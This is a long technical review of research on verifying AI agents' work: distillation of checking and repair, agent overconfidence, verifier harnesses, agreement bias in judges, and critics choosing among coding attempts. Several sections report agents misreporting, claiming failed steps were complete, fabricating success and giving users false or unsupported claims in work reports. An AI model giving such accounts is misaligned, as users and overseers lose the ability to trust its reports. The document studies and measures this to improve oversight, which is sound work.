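In their alternative, the student works until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over the same terminal with the same history, checks the solution, fixes any faults and checks it again. The team keeps only the runs that pass the official grader and trains the student only on the teacher's part of them.

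During data collection, the teacher receives detailed instructions about evidence, and the team removes these instructions before training. A test result counts only if it comes after the last relevant change. The test's expected value must not come from the program under test. When a check fails, the teacher has to consider whether the check is broken before changing the solution.

The team trained three students on about 7,500 runs each and compared them with students trained on the teacher's complete runs of the same tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The training did not include SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

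| Benchmark | Student | Before training | Teacher's complete runs | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The new method raised TerminalBench scores by 9.7 to 16.9 points. It also avoided the large losses on SWE-bench Verified that came with copying complete runs. On tasks that every version could solve, the trained students wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as before, but they needed fewer turns, so total token use fell by up to 22%.

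Better checking and repair explain only part of the gain. On average, the students' first solutions scored 5.5 points higher, and their improvement after the first solution increased by 7.2 points. The training covered only the work after a first solution, so the better first solutions are a side effect that the team has not explained.

Another test on Qwen3.5-9B varied which model wrote the first solution, while the same teacher did all the checking. Training on the student's own solutions led to 33.3% success, and training on the teacher's led to 29.2%. Solutions from two other Qwen models gave results in between, but these varied too much across three runs to be distinguished from either. The results give some support to the idea that a model learns most from seeing its own mistakes corrected.

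### Overconfidence about finished work

An agent's confidence in its work could still be useful if it were lower for wrong solutions, because a person could then review only those with low confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about four files. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model read the task and estimated the probability that the proposed change was correct. This reviewer could search the code but not run it.

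The team tried two prompts. The standard one asked for a review and an estimate, and the other told the reviewer to look for faults first.

| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate, standard review | Mean estimate, fault-finding | AUROC, standard | AUROC, fault-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

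With the standard review, all three models predicted at least twice as many successes as there were. More seriously, their estimates barely separated good work from bad, as the AUROC figures show. Estimates made before any code existed had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

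Estimates made during the work were no more informative. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a run, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell slightly more in runs that later succeeded than in runs that failed.

Asking for faults lowered the estimates and sometimes uncovered a real problem. One change that failed was supposed to add an extra identifier to a library's search results. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further and gave it 25%, because a later function would drop the identifier.

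For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the prompt lowered estimates almost equally for correct changes (11 points) and wrong ones (12 points). A developer could get about the same benefit by subtracting a constant from every estimate. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for correct changes and 18 for wrong ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that these reviewers found relevant faults. With only 100 tasks, however, both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The fault-finding review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the standard one.

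Agents that can run code still show this overconfidence. Zeng and colleagues' agents could test their work, but in 52% of failed steps they reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. Steps with such a clean report had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The report was more informative for Claude Opus 5.5, which failed 26% of the steps with a clean report and 43% of all steps, than for Grok 4.7, which failed 82% and 86%.

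Lack of time was rarely the reason, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Some agents had seen evidence of the fault and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found an invalid value where the documentation specified zero, accepted it because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Other agents invent evidence. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs by command-line coding agents, with the fabrication beginning at the point where the agent could no longer recover.

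False reports are also common in ordinary software work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Many of these claims accompany tests that did pass. In one session, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds when the agent tested it against a simulated client. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

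The team then had GPT-6 Astra compare each report with the trajectory behind it. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. With guidance based on the types of false claim the team had catalogued, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. Checking a report is easier than predicting whether a change will work, because the evidence against a false report is often already in the agent's record.

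## Verifiers added to computer-use and coding agents

Luo and colleagues' terminal agents tested their own solutions, but a developer can also give this job to a separate agent. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such a verifier in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, using the software issues of SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop applications such as a spreadsheet, an email program and an image editor. The two versions of their paper report opposite effects of the verifier on OSWorld.

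### Two versions of one experiment

A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and when a run ends. Pan and colleagues wrote the harness's policy as text documents instead of code, so they could add or remove one module at a time by editing the text. A main agent reads the documents and launches other agents to do the work.

One optional module is a verifier. It is instructed to compare a candidate answer with the original task, break the answer's claim into checkable parts, and run at least one independent check of a central point where feasible. It returns a verdict and a report, but it is not allowed to repair the answer.

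| | March 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
| SWE-bench Verified, without and with the verifier | 75.2%, 74.4% | 73.0%, 73.2% |
| The same in tasks solved | 94, 93 of 125 | 365, 366 of 500 |
| OSWorld, without and with the verifier | 41.7%, 33.3% | 44.4%, 52.8% |
| The same in tasks solved | 15, 12 of 36 | 16, 19 of 36 |

The March version used 125 programming tasks and 36 desktop tasks, and the team promised to rerun the tests. The table's sample sizes for the later version are inferred from its scores. Its OSWorld scores for individual modules all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 36. Its SWE-bench scores fit the full benchmark of 500 tasks, where each task is worth 0.2 points, but not a sample of 125, where each is worth 0.8. The rerun therefore seems to have enlarged the programming sample and left the desktop sample at 36.

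With the verifier, the agent completed three fewer desktop tasks in March and three more in the later version. Three tasks out of 36 is 8.3 percentage points, and the published figure of 8.4 comes from subtracting rounded percentages.

### What three tasks can show

If the verifier has no effect, any task whose result changes is equally likely to change in either direction. If exactly three tasks changed, the chance that all three would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. If five tasks changed, four one way and one the other, the chance of a split at least that uneven is 37.5%. A net change of three tasks is therefore weak evidence however many tasks changed, and neither version establishes whether the verifier helps or harms on OSWorld. Settling the question would require testing on many more tasks.

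The model and the starting agent also changed between the versions. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. The verifier may have harmed GPT-5.4 and helped GPT-5.4-mini, but chance alone could easily explain both results.

The programming result in the later version is more informative. Even if the verifier changed the outcome of 50 of the 500 tasks, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 14 tasks, or 3 points. The total changed by one task, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely with that model. In the March version, the agent with a verifier cost more per programming task than the starting agent and solved one task fewer.

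Some commentary still relies on the March figures. The web article *Harness Engineering Delivers 6x Agent Performance Over Models* states that verifiers hurt performance, citing the 8.4-point loss on OSWorld. The later figures reversed that result, and a loss of three tasks was too small to support a general claim about verifiers.

### When the verifier and the benchmark disagree

Pan and colleagues attribute the verifier's failures to mismatched criteria. They argue that a verifier helps when it checks nearly the same thing as the benchmark's final test and can mislead when its criteria for success differ.

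The paper's main example is sympy-23950, a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The starting agent solved it. In the run with a verifier, the agent reported in its final response that a separate verifier had judged the problem solved, but the official evaluation failed on a test called test_as_set, which checks something different from what the verifier had checked.

The verifier clearly missed the error in this patch, but that doesn't show that it caused the failure. Its approval can't explain why the agent wrote a wrong patch in this run and a correct one without the verifier. The agent also failed this task with each of four other modules, including one that only required it to write down its evidence. The additional instructions may have distracted the agent from a simple repair, or the result may vary from run to run.

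In django-11734, a task from the web framework Django, the verifier's criterion did match the benchmark's. The bug concerned database queries nested inside other queries. The verifier reran the relevant tests and inspected the generated SQL to see whether the inner query referred to the right columns of the outer one. It approved the patch, which also passed the official evaluation.

The team explains both the loss in March and the later gain the same way, so neither result tests the explanation. A test would keep the model and tasks fixed and vary only how closely the verifier's criterion matches the benchmark's.

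In the March version, the team also rebuilt OS-Symphony, an existing desktop agent, in their text-based system. The original often stopped when the screen looked right. The rebuilt agent more often finished by reopening the file it had written or by querying the system. It succeeded on 47.2% of tasks, compared with 30.4% for the original. However, the rebuild changed the whole harness, so better final checks may explain only part of the difference.

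### Verifiers that approve too much

Many verifiers for computer-use agents must judge a run from only screenshots and a list of actions. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can do this. It used about 1,300 runs from two agents. One agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded on 47% of its tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of simulated shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites. The other, UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained to operate computers, succeeded on 22% of its tasks in OSWorld.

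Each verifier received the task and the full trajectory and labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. The team counted partial successes as failures. They used the verdicts of the benchmarks' grading scripts as the correct answers, after repairing faults in the VisualWebArena scripts. On a separate set of runs labelled by people, the original scripts matched the human verdict 85% of the time and the repaired scripts 98%.

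The verifiers tended to approve whatever the agent had done, a tendency the team calls agreement bias. The table shows percentages for five of the models, with the usual single-step judgement and with the team's two-step remedy.

| Verifier | Failures caught, one step | Failures caught, two steps | False alarm rate, one step | False alarm rate, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 65 | 4 | 8 |
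| Llama 4 Maverick | 44 | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 14 | 15 |

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba also approved too many runs by the Gemini agent, so a preference for a model's own work doesn't fully explain the bias. The bias also depends on how capable the verifier is relative to the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of a web agent built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught only 28% of the newer agent's failures.

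Short runs were harder to judge than long ones. Averaged over three models, the one-step verifiers caught 41% of failures in OSWorld runs of up to ten steps and 89% in runs of more than thirty. Only 2% of those long runs succeeded, and the failures were often obvious, such as when the agent kept opening irrelevant applications. Testing a verifier mostly on runs like these will overstate how well it detects failures.

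Several common remedies made little difference. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 44% of failures when it gave a verdict directly, 47% when it reasoned first, and 48% when the majority of eight verdicts was used. Voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share, and for many failed runs the model was more likely to approve than to reject. Detailed criteria written for the benchmark raised detection to 53% but also increased false alarms. Allowing only "success" or "failure" reduced detection to 36%, because the verifier could no longer put doubtful runs in a middle category.

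Calibration did not help much either. When the team asked for a confidence score instead of a label, 74% of runs scored in the top tenth of the scale. A correction fitted to 605 other runs raised detection only from 37% to 40%, because rescaling cannot separate runs with the same score.

### Describing success before judging the run

The remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two model calls. First, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot, but none of the agent's actions, and describes how people usually do such a task. Then it receives that description and the full trajectory, and gives its verdict.

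In one VisualWebArena task, the user asked for the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped. The one-step verifier marked the task as a success and wrote that the item was the cheapest, though the agent had never compared prices.

In the two-step version, the model's description included sorting the results by price, checking the packaging and proceeding to checkout. Given this description, the model judged the run a partial success because the agent had neither sorted the results nor confirmed the word on the packaging. It still did not mention that the agent had not checked out, although the description included that step.

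Most of the benefit comes from asking for the description and the verdict in separate calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of failures when one prompt asked for both, barely more than the 47% it caught without a description. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised the figure to 67%, and a prompt written specially for the first call raised it to 71%. According to Andrade and colleagues, a model that can already see the run tends to write a description that fits it.

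The stricter verifier also raises more false alarms. On VisualWebArena, the two-step method with Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 24 percentage points more of the failures but wrongly rejected 6 points more of the successes. If those rates held for other agents, the method would make verdicts more accurate only for agents that fail more than 20% of their tasks (6/(24 + 6), by the same calculation as for the break-even failure rate). The web agent failed 53% of its tasks, but many newer agents may fail less than 20% of the work their developers give them.

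Some of the false alarms are debatable. An agent asked to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes bought the first search result, which happened to satisfy the grading script. The two-step verifier rejected the run because the agent had not checked that the print was the cheapest. The benchmark counts this rejection as an error, but a customer who wanted the lowest price might also have rejected the run. Here the mismatch of criteria that Pan and colleagues describe arises because the grading script requires less than the task does.

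### What happens after a rejection

Andrade and colleagues then connected the verifiers to running agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier in both benchmarks. When an agent reported that it had finished, the verifier judged the run. If it found the task incomplete, the system added its feedback to the agent's context and the agent continued. The team also tested verifiers that judged the run every five steps. Success rates, in percent, are averages over three runs.

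| Benchmark | When the verifier judges | No verifier | One-step verifier | Two-step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | At the end | 45.0 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| | Every five steps | 45.0 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| OSWorld | At the end | 21.7 | 23.4 | 24.9 |
| | Every five steps | 21.7 | 24.3 | 26.5 |

The one-step verifier raised the success rate on VisualWebArena by about one percentage point, while the two-step verifier raised it by nine. The agent used 1.5 times as many tokens with the one-step verifier as it did alone, and 2.2 times as many with the two-step verifier. When the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash was both agent and verifier, the success rate stayed at 36% with one-step verification and rose to 40% with two-step verification.

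The team also traced how the two-step verifier's interventions affected each task. The table below converts their percentages to counts for 1,000 tasks at the base success rate of 45%. The second and last rows follow by subtraction.

| Agent's work before any intervention | Verdict | Final result | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rejected | Correct | 100 |
| Wrong | Rejected or accepted | Wrong | 450 |
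| Correct | Rejected (false alarm) | Correct | 66 |
| Correct | Rejected (false alarm) | Wrong | 8 |
| Correct | Accepted | Correct | 376 |

The recovery rate is 18% (100 of 550) and the disruption rate is just under 2% (8 of 450), so the break-even failure rate is about 9%. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues' critic had almost the same recovery rate, 17%, but a disruption rate of 19%.

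Timing probably explains part of the difference. A verifier that waits for the agent to finish can't interrupt its first steps, and every run it accepts ends as it would have without a verifier. The agent also has a complete answer by then, which it can resubmit if it finds nothing wrong. The agent still succeeded in 66 of the 74 cases where the verifier raised a false alarm. In one case, a user asked for the engine hours of a red boat in an advertisement. The agent answered correctly, but the verifier sent it back twice, first to search for the boat and then to open the listing. The agent gave the same answer each time.

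The verifier caused harm when it added an unnecessary requirement that used up the agent's remaining steps. One request allowed an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent found an acceptable one, but the verifier required the cheapest across both states. The agent couldn't get back to the Ohio listings to compare prices and ran out of steps. In a real shop, an agent could also place a second order if the verifier wrongly reported a failure after checkout.

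Most of the failing runs still failed with the verifier in place. If the verifier caught 71% of the failures, as it did on recorded runs, it rejected about 390 of the 550 wrong results, and the agent then corrected about a quarter of those. In one success, the agent had chosen a suitable product that wasn't the cheapest. After the verifier objected, the agent went back, sorted by price and picked the right one. In another case, the verifier correctly told the agent to calculate shipping costs before writing a review, but the agent responded with a series of bad actions and never recovered.

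The verifier missed the rest of the failing runs, sometimes because it shared a weakness with the agent. For example, both miscounted the objects in an image.

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the live test, with 14% of failing runs rescued and a total gain of 5 points. This report uses the main results, which are consistent with one another, since 100 rescues and 8 losses in 1,000 tasks give the reported gain of about nine points.

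Like Tanveer's experiment, this one had no control that sent agents back without specific feedback, so some of the nine points may come from agents simply continuing to work. The one-step verifier doesn't serve as that control, because it rejected far fewer of the failing runs.

A separate test on VisualWebArena used the verdicts to guide Reflexion-style retries. With the one-step verifier, success soon levelled off. After three rounds, success had risen by up to 10.4 points with the two-step verifier and by up to 21 points with verdicts from the grading scripts, so better verdicts could add considerably more.

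### Checking at the end or every five steps

The team expected frequent checks to matter on OSWorld because UI-TARS often strayed from its task early and reached states hard to recover from, for instance by deleting a file. The agent could take up to 50 steps, so a verifier acting every five steps could correct it long before it declared the task finished.

Agents checked more often scored higher in all four comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 points. With 369 tasks and three runs, two OSWorld averages can easily differ by a point or two by chance. On VisualWebArena, checking more often added 0.8 or 0.9 points, while replacing the one-step verifier with the two-step one added about eight. On OSWorld, the two changes had about the same effect.

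With the two-step verifier, the effect of more frequent checking varied across OSWorld applications. Checking every five steps instead of at the end raised success from 36% to 47% in the email program Thunderbird and from 30% to 35% in the Chrome browser. It lowered success from 35% to 29% in the presentation program Impress and from 62% to 57% in the code editor VS Code. Each group contains only a fraction of the 369 tasks, so these differences may not replicate, but they don't support a rule that more checking is always better.

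A verifier that runs partway through a task should judge whether the agent can still reach the goal from its current state. If it checks only whether the task is complete, it will reject good runs along with bad ones, because every unfinished run is incomplete. In one test, a simulated robot had to hang a tool on a hook. The verifier had an additional label, "in progress", and judged the scene every 20 time steps. A negative verdict made the robot plan its movements again. The robot succeeded in 24% of trials without a verifier, 16% with a one-step verifier and 32% with a two-step one. Each setup had 50 trials, so each verifier's result differed from the result without one by only four trials, which could be chance.

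Frequent checks are easiest to justify when mistakes are hard to undo and the agent rarely corrects them itself. But a verifier that runs every five steps may not detect a deleted file until four actions later. If the agent can't restore the file, the verifier has to check the deletion before the agent carries it out.

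## Critics that choose among finished coding attempts

A verifier that checks an agent every five steps can correct it early, but it can also disrupt a run that was going well. Post-hoc selection avoids this risk by letting the agent finish several attempts without interruption, all from the same starting point. A critic then scores the attempts and submits one. In coding, each attempt runs in its own copy of the repository and ends in a patch, a set of proposed changes to the code. The other patches can be discarded.

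A critic that chooses among finished attempts can't change them. If its scores are unrelated to correctness, its choice is effectively random, and the agent succeeds as often as it would with a single run. Selection lowers the success rate only if the critic tends to score wrong attempts above correct ones. A critic that interrupts an attempt can also make it worse, and MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA with a critic of this kind.

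Eight attempts use about eight times as much computing time as one, but they can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest.

### The OpenHands critic

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for the open-source coding agent OpenHands on about 150,000 pieces of work from real sessions with users. Few of these had a known outcome. For 4%, the team could measure "code survival", the share of the agent's lines that remained when developers merged the change. To learn from the rest, the team had OpenAI's o3 model label each piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to predict both the features and code survival. It scores a piece of work in about a second.

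The team tested it on SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts per task by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The choice between attempts matters only on the 148 of 500 tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Attempt submitted | Success on the 148 mixed tasks | Success on all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.9% | 73.2% |
| Critic's choice of 2 | 66.7% | 75.7% |
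| Critic's choice of 4 | 72.6% | 77.6% |
| Critic's choice of 8 | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| Perfect choice of 8 | 100% | about 86% |

The paper doesn't label the right-hand figures as covering the whole benchmark, but they match the results on the 148 tasks almost exactly if all eight attempts solved about 280 other tasks. The same calculation gives the 86% figure for a perfect choice. The paper's headline gain of 15.9 points therefore amounts to 4.6 points across the whole benchmark, a little over a third of what a perfect choice would add. Going from four attempts to eight doubled the cost and added 0.2 points.

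Part of the gain probably comes from choosing between the two models. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, on tasks where that model had mixed results, it beat a random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. When the four attempts came from both models, the gain on tasks with mixed results was 14.8 points. The critic may have learned to favour the stronger model's work, which would not help a developer who runs only that model.

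Critics trained in other ways did worse. One trained only on benchmark runs reached 45.6% when choosing among eight attempts, 12.3 points below a random choice, although its AUROC on SWE-bench was 0.59. An AUROC pooled over many tasks doesn't show how well a critic ranks attempts at the same task. On real sessions, the same critic's AUROC was 0.45 to 0.48, no better than guessing. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to the messiness of real work, where goals change and success often means passing a colleague's review.

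The system can also save computing time by running attempts one after another and stopping at the first whose score passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues report that this took 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random choice by 17.7 points. That gain is hard to reconcile with the table, because it implies 75.6% success on the mixed tasks, more than the critic achieved when choosing among all eight attempts. The critic that chose worse than chance also reportedly gained 12.9 points from early stopping. The two tests may use different baselines, and a developer should measure the gain again before relying on it.

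The OpenHands product can use the same critic to trigger revisions. According to its documentation, an optional setting sends the agent back to improve its work when the critic's score is below 0.6, up to three times by default. This brings back the risk that the agent will damage correct work.

### The Nebius critics

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tested selection with weaker agents, which left more room for improvement. The team, from the cloud company Nebius, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the critic, using 80,000 successful and failed runs. The results below are for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

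| Agent | One attempt | Critic's choice of 5 | Critic's choice of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | 22.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 34.0% | not tested |

"One attempt" here could include up to ten restarts if the agent broke down before submitting a patch. Without these restarts, the Qwen agent's success rate was 16.2% with one attempt and 31.3% when the critic chose among ten. GPT-4o's gain was six tasks out of 50, which is still notable because the critic was based on a less capable model and had not been trained on any GPT-4o runs.

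This critic produced its score in one pass, without reasoning. Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, also from 2025, trained critics to reason about an attempt before judging it good or bad. With prompting alone, the model approved too many attempts. In the first round of training, most of the example attempts were failures, and the critic learned to answer "bad" regardless of its own reasoning.

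After balancing the data, the developers changed the rewards to penalize the critic for accepting wrong attempts. In one version, the critic received 1 point for rejecting a wrong attempt, 0.8 for accepting a correct one, 0 for rejecting a correct one, and -0.5 for accepting a wrong one. This imbalance suits selection because another correct attempt may remain after the critic rejects one, but the task fails if a single wrong attempt gets the top score.

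Nebius ran each critic ten times on every attempt and averaged the verdicts into a score. A critic trained to avoid misses chose best among ten attempts, and the one trained with equal rewards for every right verdict chose worst. However, the lenient, prompted critic did about as well as one of the strict ones. On some tasks, the strict critic gave every attempt a score of zero while the lenient one found the correct attempt. A critic's average error rates therefore don't fully determine how well it will choose.

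None of the critics chose as well as a perfect selector would. The developers read the cases in which a strict critic had confidently approved a wrong patch and found the mistakes understandable. In one, the agent had to make an argument of a Django function optional. It changed the function and its own test passed, but a wrapper in another file, which calls that function, needed the same change. The agent had never searched for the wrapper, so nothing in the trajectory could have alerted the critic. Nebius suggests running the patches to make further progress.

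### The limit set by misses

If the critic accepts or rejects each attempt and the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, the critic's misses put a ceiling on success. Suppose attempts at a task are independent and each is correct with probability q. The critic accepts correct attempts at rate h and wrong ones at rate f, which is its miss rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability qh, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − q)f. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is therefore:

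qh / (qh + (1 − q)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Further attempts only make it more likely that the critic accepts something. If s is the chance that it accepts any one attempt, qh + (1 − q)f, then it accepts at least one of N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the success rate is the product of the two. With q = 0.3 and h = 0.9, it works out as follows:

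| Miss rate f | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| 5% | 27% | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| 0% | 27% | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Perfect choice | 30% | 83% | 97% | 100% |

Five attempts checked by a critic that misses 5% of wrong solutions succeed more often than any number of attempts checked by one that misses 20%. False alarms, where the critic rejects a correct solution, matter much less because a later correct attempt can still be accepted. A verifier that never accepts a wrong solution but has a 10% false alarm rate needs only a few more attempts than a perfect one to reach the same success rate.

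When an agent makes only one attempt, a critic can only lower the success rate, because rejecting that attempt leaves no other to submit. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, using recorded runs by a 32-billion-parameter agent and a language model that judged its patches. Submitting a single patch only if the judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the judge must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches. Iyengar's planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

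The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average over tasks can give badly wrong results. Llama-3-8B solves problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On a task where only 2% of attempts are correct (q = 0.02), a critic that accepts 90% of correct attempts (h = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2) will accept mostly incorrect attempts, and only 8% of those it accepts will be correct.

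Changing the agent changes f as well as q. Among 17 models writing short Python programs, the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024). However, that paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reported a different quantity, the share of passing programs that were wrong, and found it was higher for weaker models. The formula shows how both results can hold. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, but most of its programs are correct, so those that pass are still less likely to be wrong.

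Stroebl and colleagues concluded that a cheaper, weaker model cannot catch up with a strong model, however many attempts it makes, if the strong model's single attempt is correct more often than the weaker model's accepted attempts. On the Python problems, several models could never have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited computing time.

### When more attempts make the result worse

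In the table above, success levels off but never falls. It can fall with more attempts if the system submits the one with the highest score, as the OpenHands and Nebius systems do. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct and the critic gives each of those a score of 0.8. It gives most wrong attempts 0.3, but one wrong attempt in twenty fools it into giving 0.95. With N attempts, the system succeeds only if at least one is correct and none fools the critic, which has probability 0.965^N − 0.665^N.

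| Attempts | Submit the top-scored attempt | Submit a random attempt scoring at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 71% | 78% |
| 10 | 68% | 88% |
| 20 | 49% | 90% |
| 50 | 17% | 90% |

The critic is the same in both columns. Each new attempt may contain an error that the critic scores too highly, and because the system always chooses the attempt with the highest score, it will submit that error once it exists. With enough attempts, only the critic's accuracy on the attempts it scores highest matters. This is over-optimisation, in which selecting for high scores also selects for mistakes in the scoring.

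Real critics can do worse when they have more attempts to choose from. Without the 24 behavioural labels, Wang and colleagues' critic had a success rate of 68.7% on the mixed tasks when choosing from four attempts and 63.6% when choosing from eight. The drop amounts to about seven tasks, so some of it may be due to chance. With the labels, the success rate instead rose from 72.6% with four attempts to 73.8% with eight.

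Zainullina and colleagues saw the same process within runs when they also let their critic choose the agent's next action from several candidates. This raised success but inflated the critic's scores for runs that went on to fail. They expect that a robust critic would need several rounds of retraining on the misleading runs this search finds.

Submitting the top-scoring answer sometimes works better than choosing at random among accepted answers. Iyengar compared the two methods using recorded answers and verdicts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and scoring models was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random accepted answer. On the science questions of GPQA, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a random answer accepted by a single judge.

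If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, more attempts can do harm even while the success rate is still rising. Stroebl and colleagues had models write programs until one passed the standard tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. When the penalty for a buggy program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they analysed, even with free computing time. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so a program that passed only after many tries was usually for a hard task and was more likely to be wrong.

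### When the critic shares the agent's mistake

More verdicts help only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed success on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it added 4.8 points with 64 answers to choose from.

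He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, created a shared mistake on purpose. They added one misleading sentence to the description of a programming task and left the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and the system selected one using tests that a model had written from the same description. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Benchmark | Description | First attempt | Selected from 64 | Perfect choice from 64 |
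|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Original | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% |
| | Misleading | 69.4% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Original | 74.5% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| | Misleading | 66.6% | 80.3% | 88.4% |

On HumanEval+, the misleading sentence lowered the success rate of the selected program by 13.8 points. Of that drop, 6.5 points came from problems where none of the 64 programs was correct any more, and 7.3 came from problems where a correct program was available but the system chose a wrong one. The model had written fewer tests that contradicted the sentence, so programs that relied on its false claim passed. When He and colleagues removed the sentence only from the instructions for writing tests, the system overlooked fewer correct programs.

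The models are small and old by current standards, and real task descriptions are seldom sabotaged. But ambiguous descriptions are common, and an agent that misreads one may make the same mistake in every attempt. The attempts are then not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### When selection is unavailable

A critic can choose among finished attempts only if the agent can make several and let just one take effect. A coding agent with its own copy of the repository can do this unless an attempt publishes a package, changes a live database or emails a colleague. An agent that talks to a customer can't, because the customer won't repeat the conversation for each attempt. The attempts could use a simulated customer instead, but the real one may answer differently.

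A developer can sometimes delay irreversible actions until a critic has chosen among several attempts. In the cracked kettle example, each attempt could read the order and the returns policy and propose a decision. The system would make a payment only after the critic had chosen a proposal. This doesn't help if the agent needs the result of an irreversible action before it can continue.

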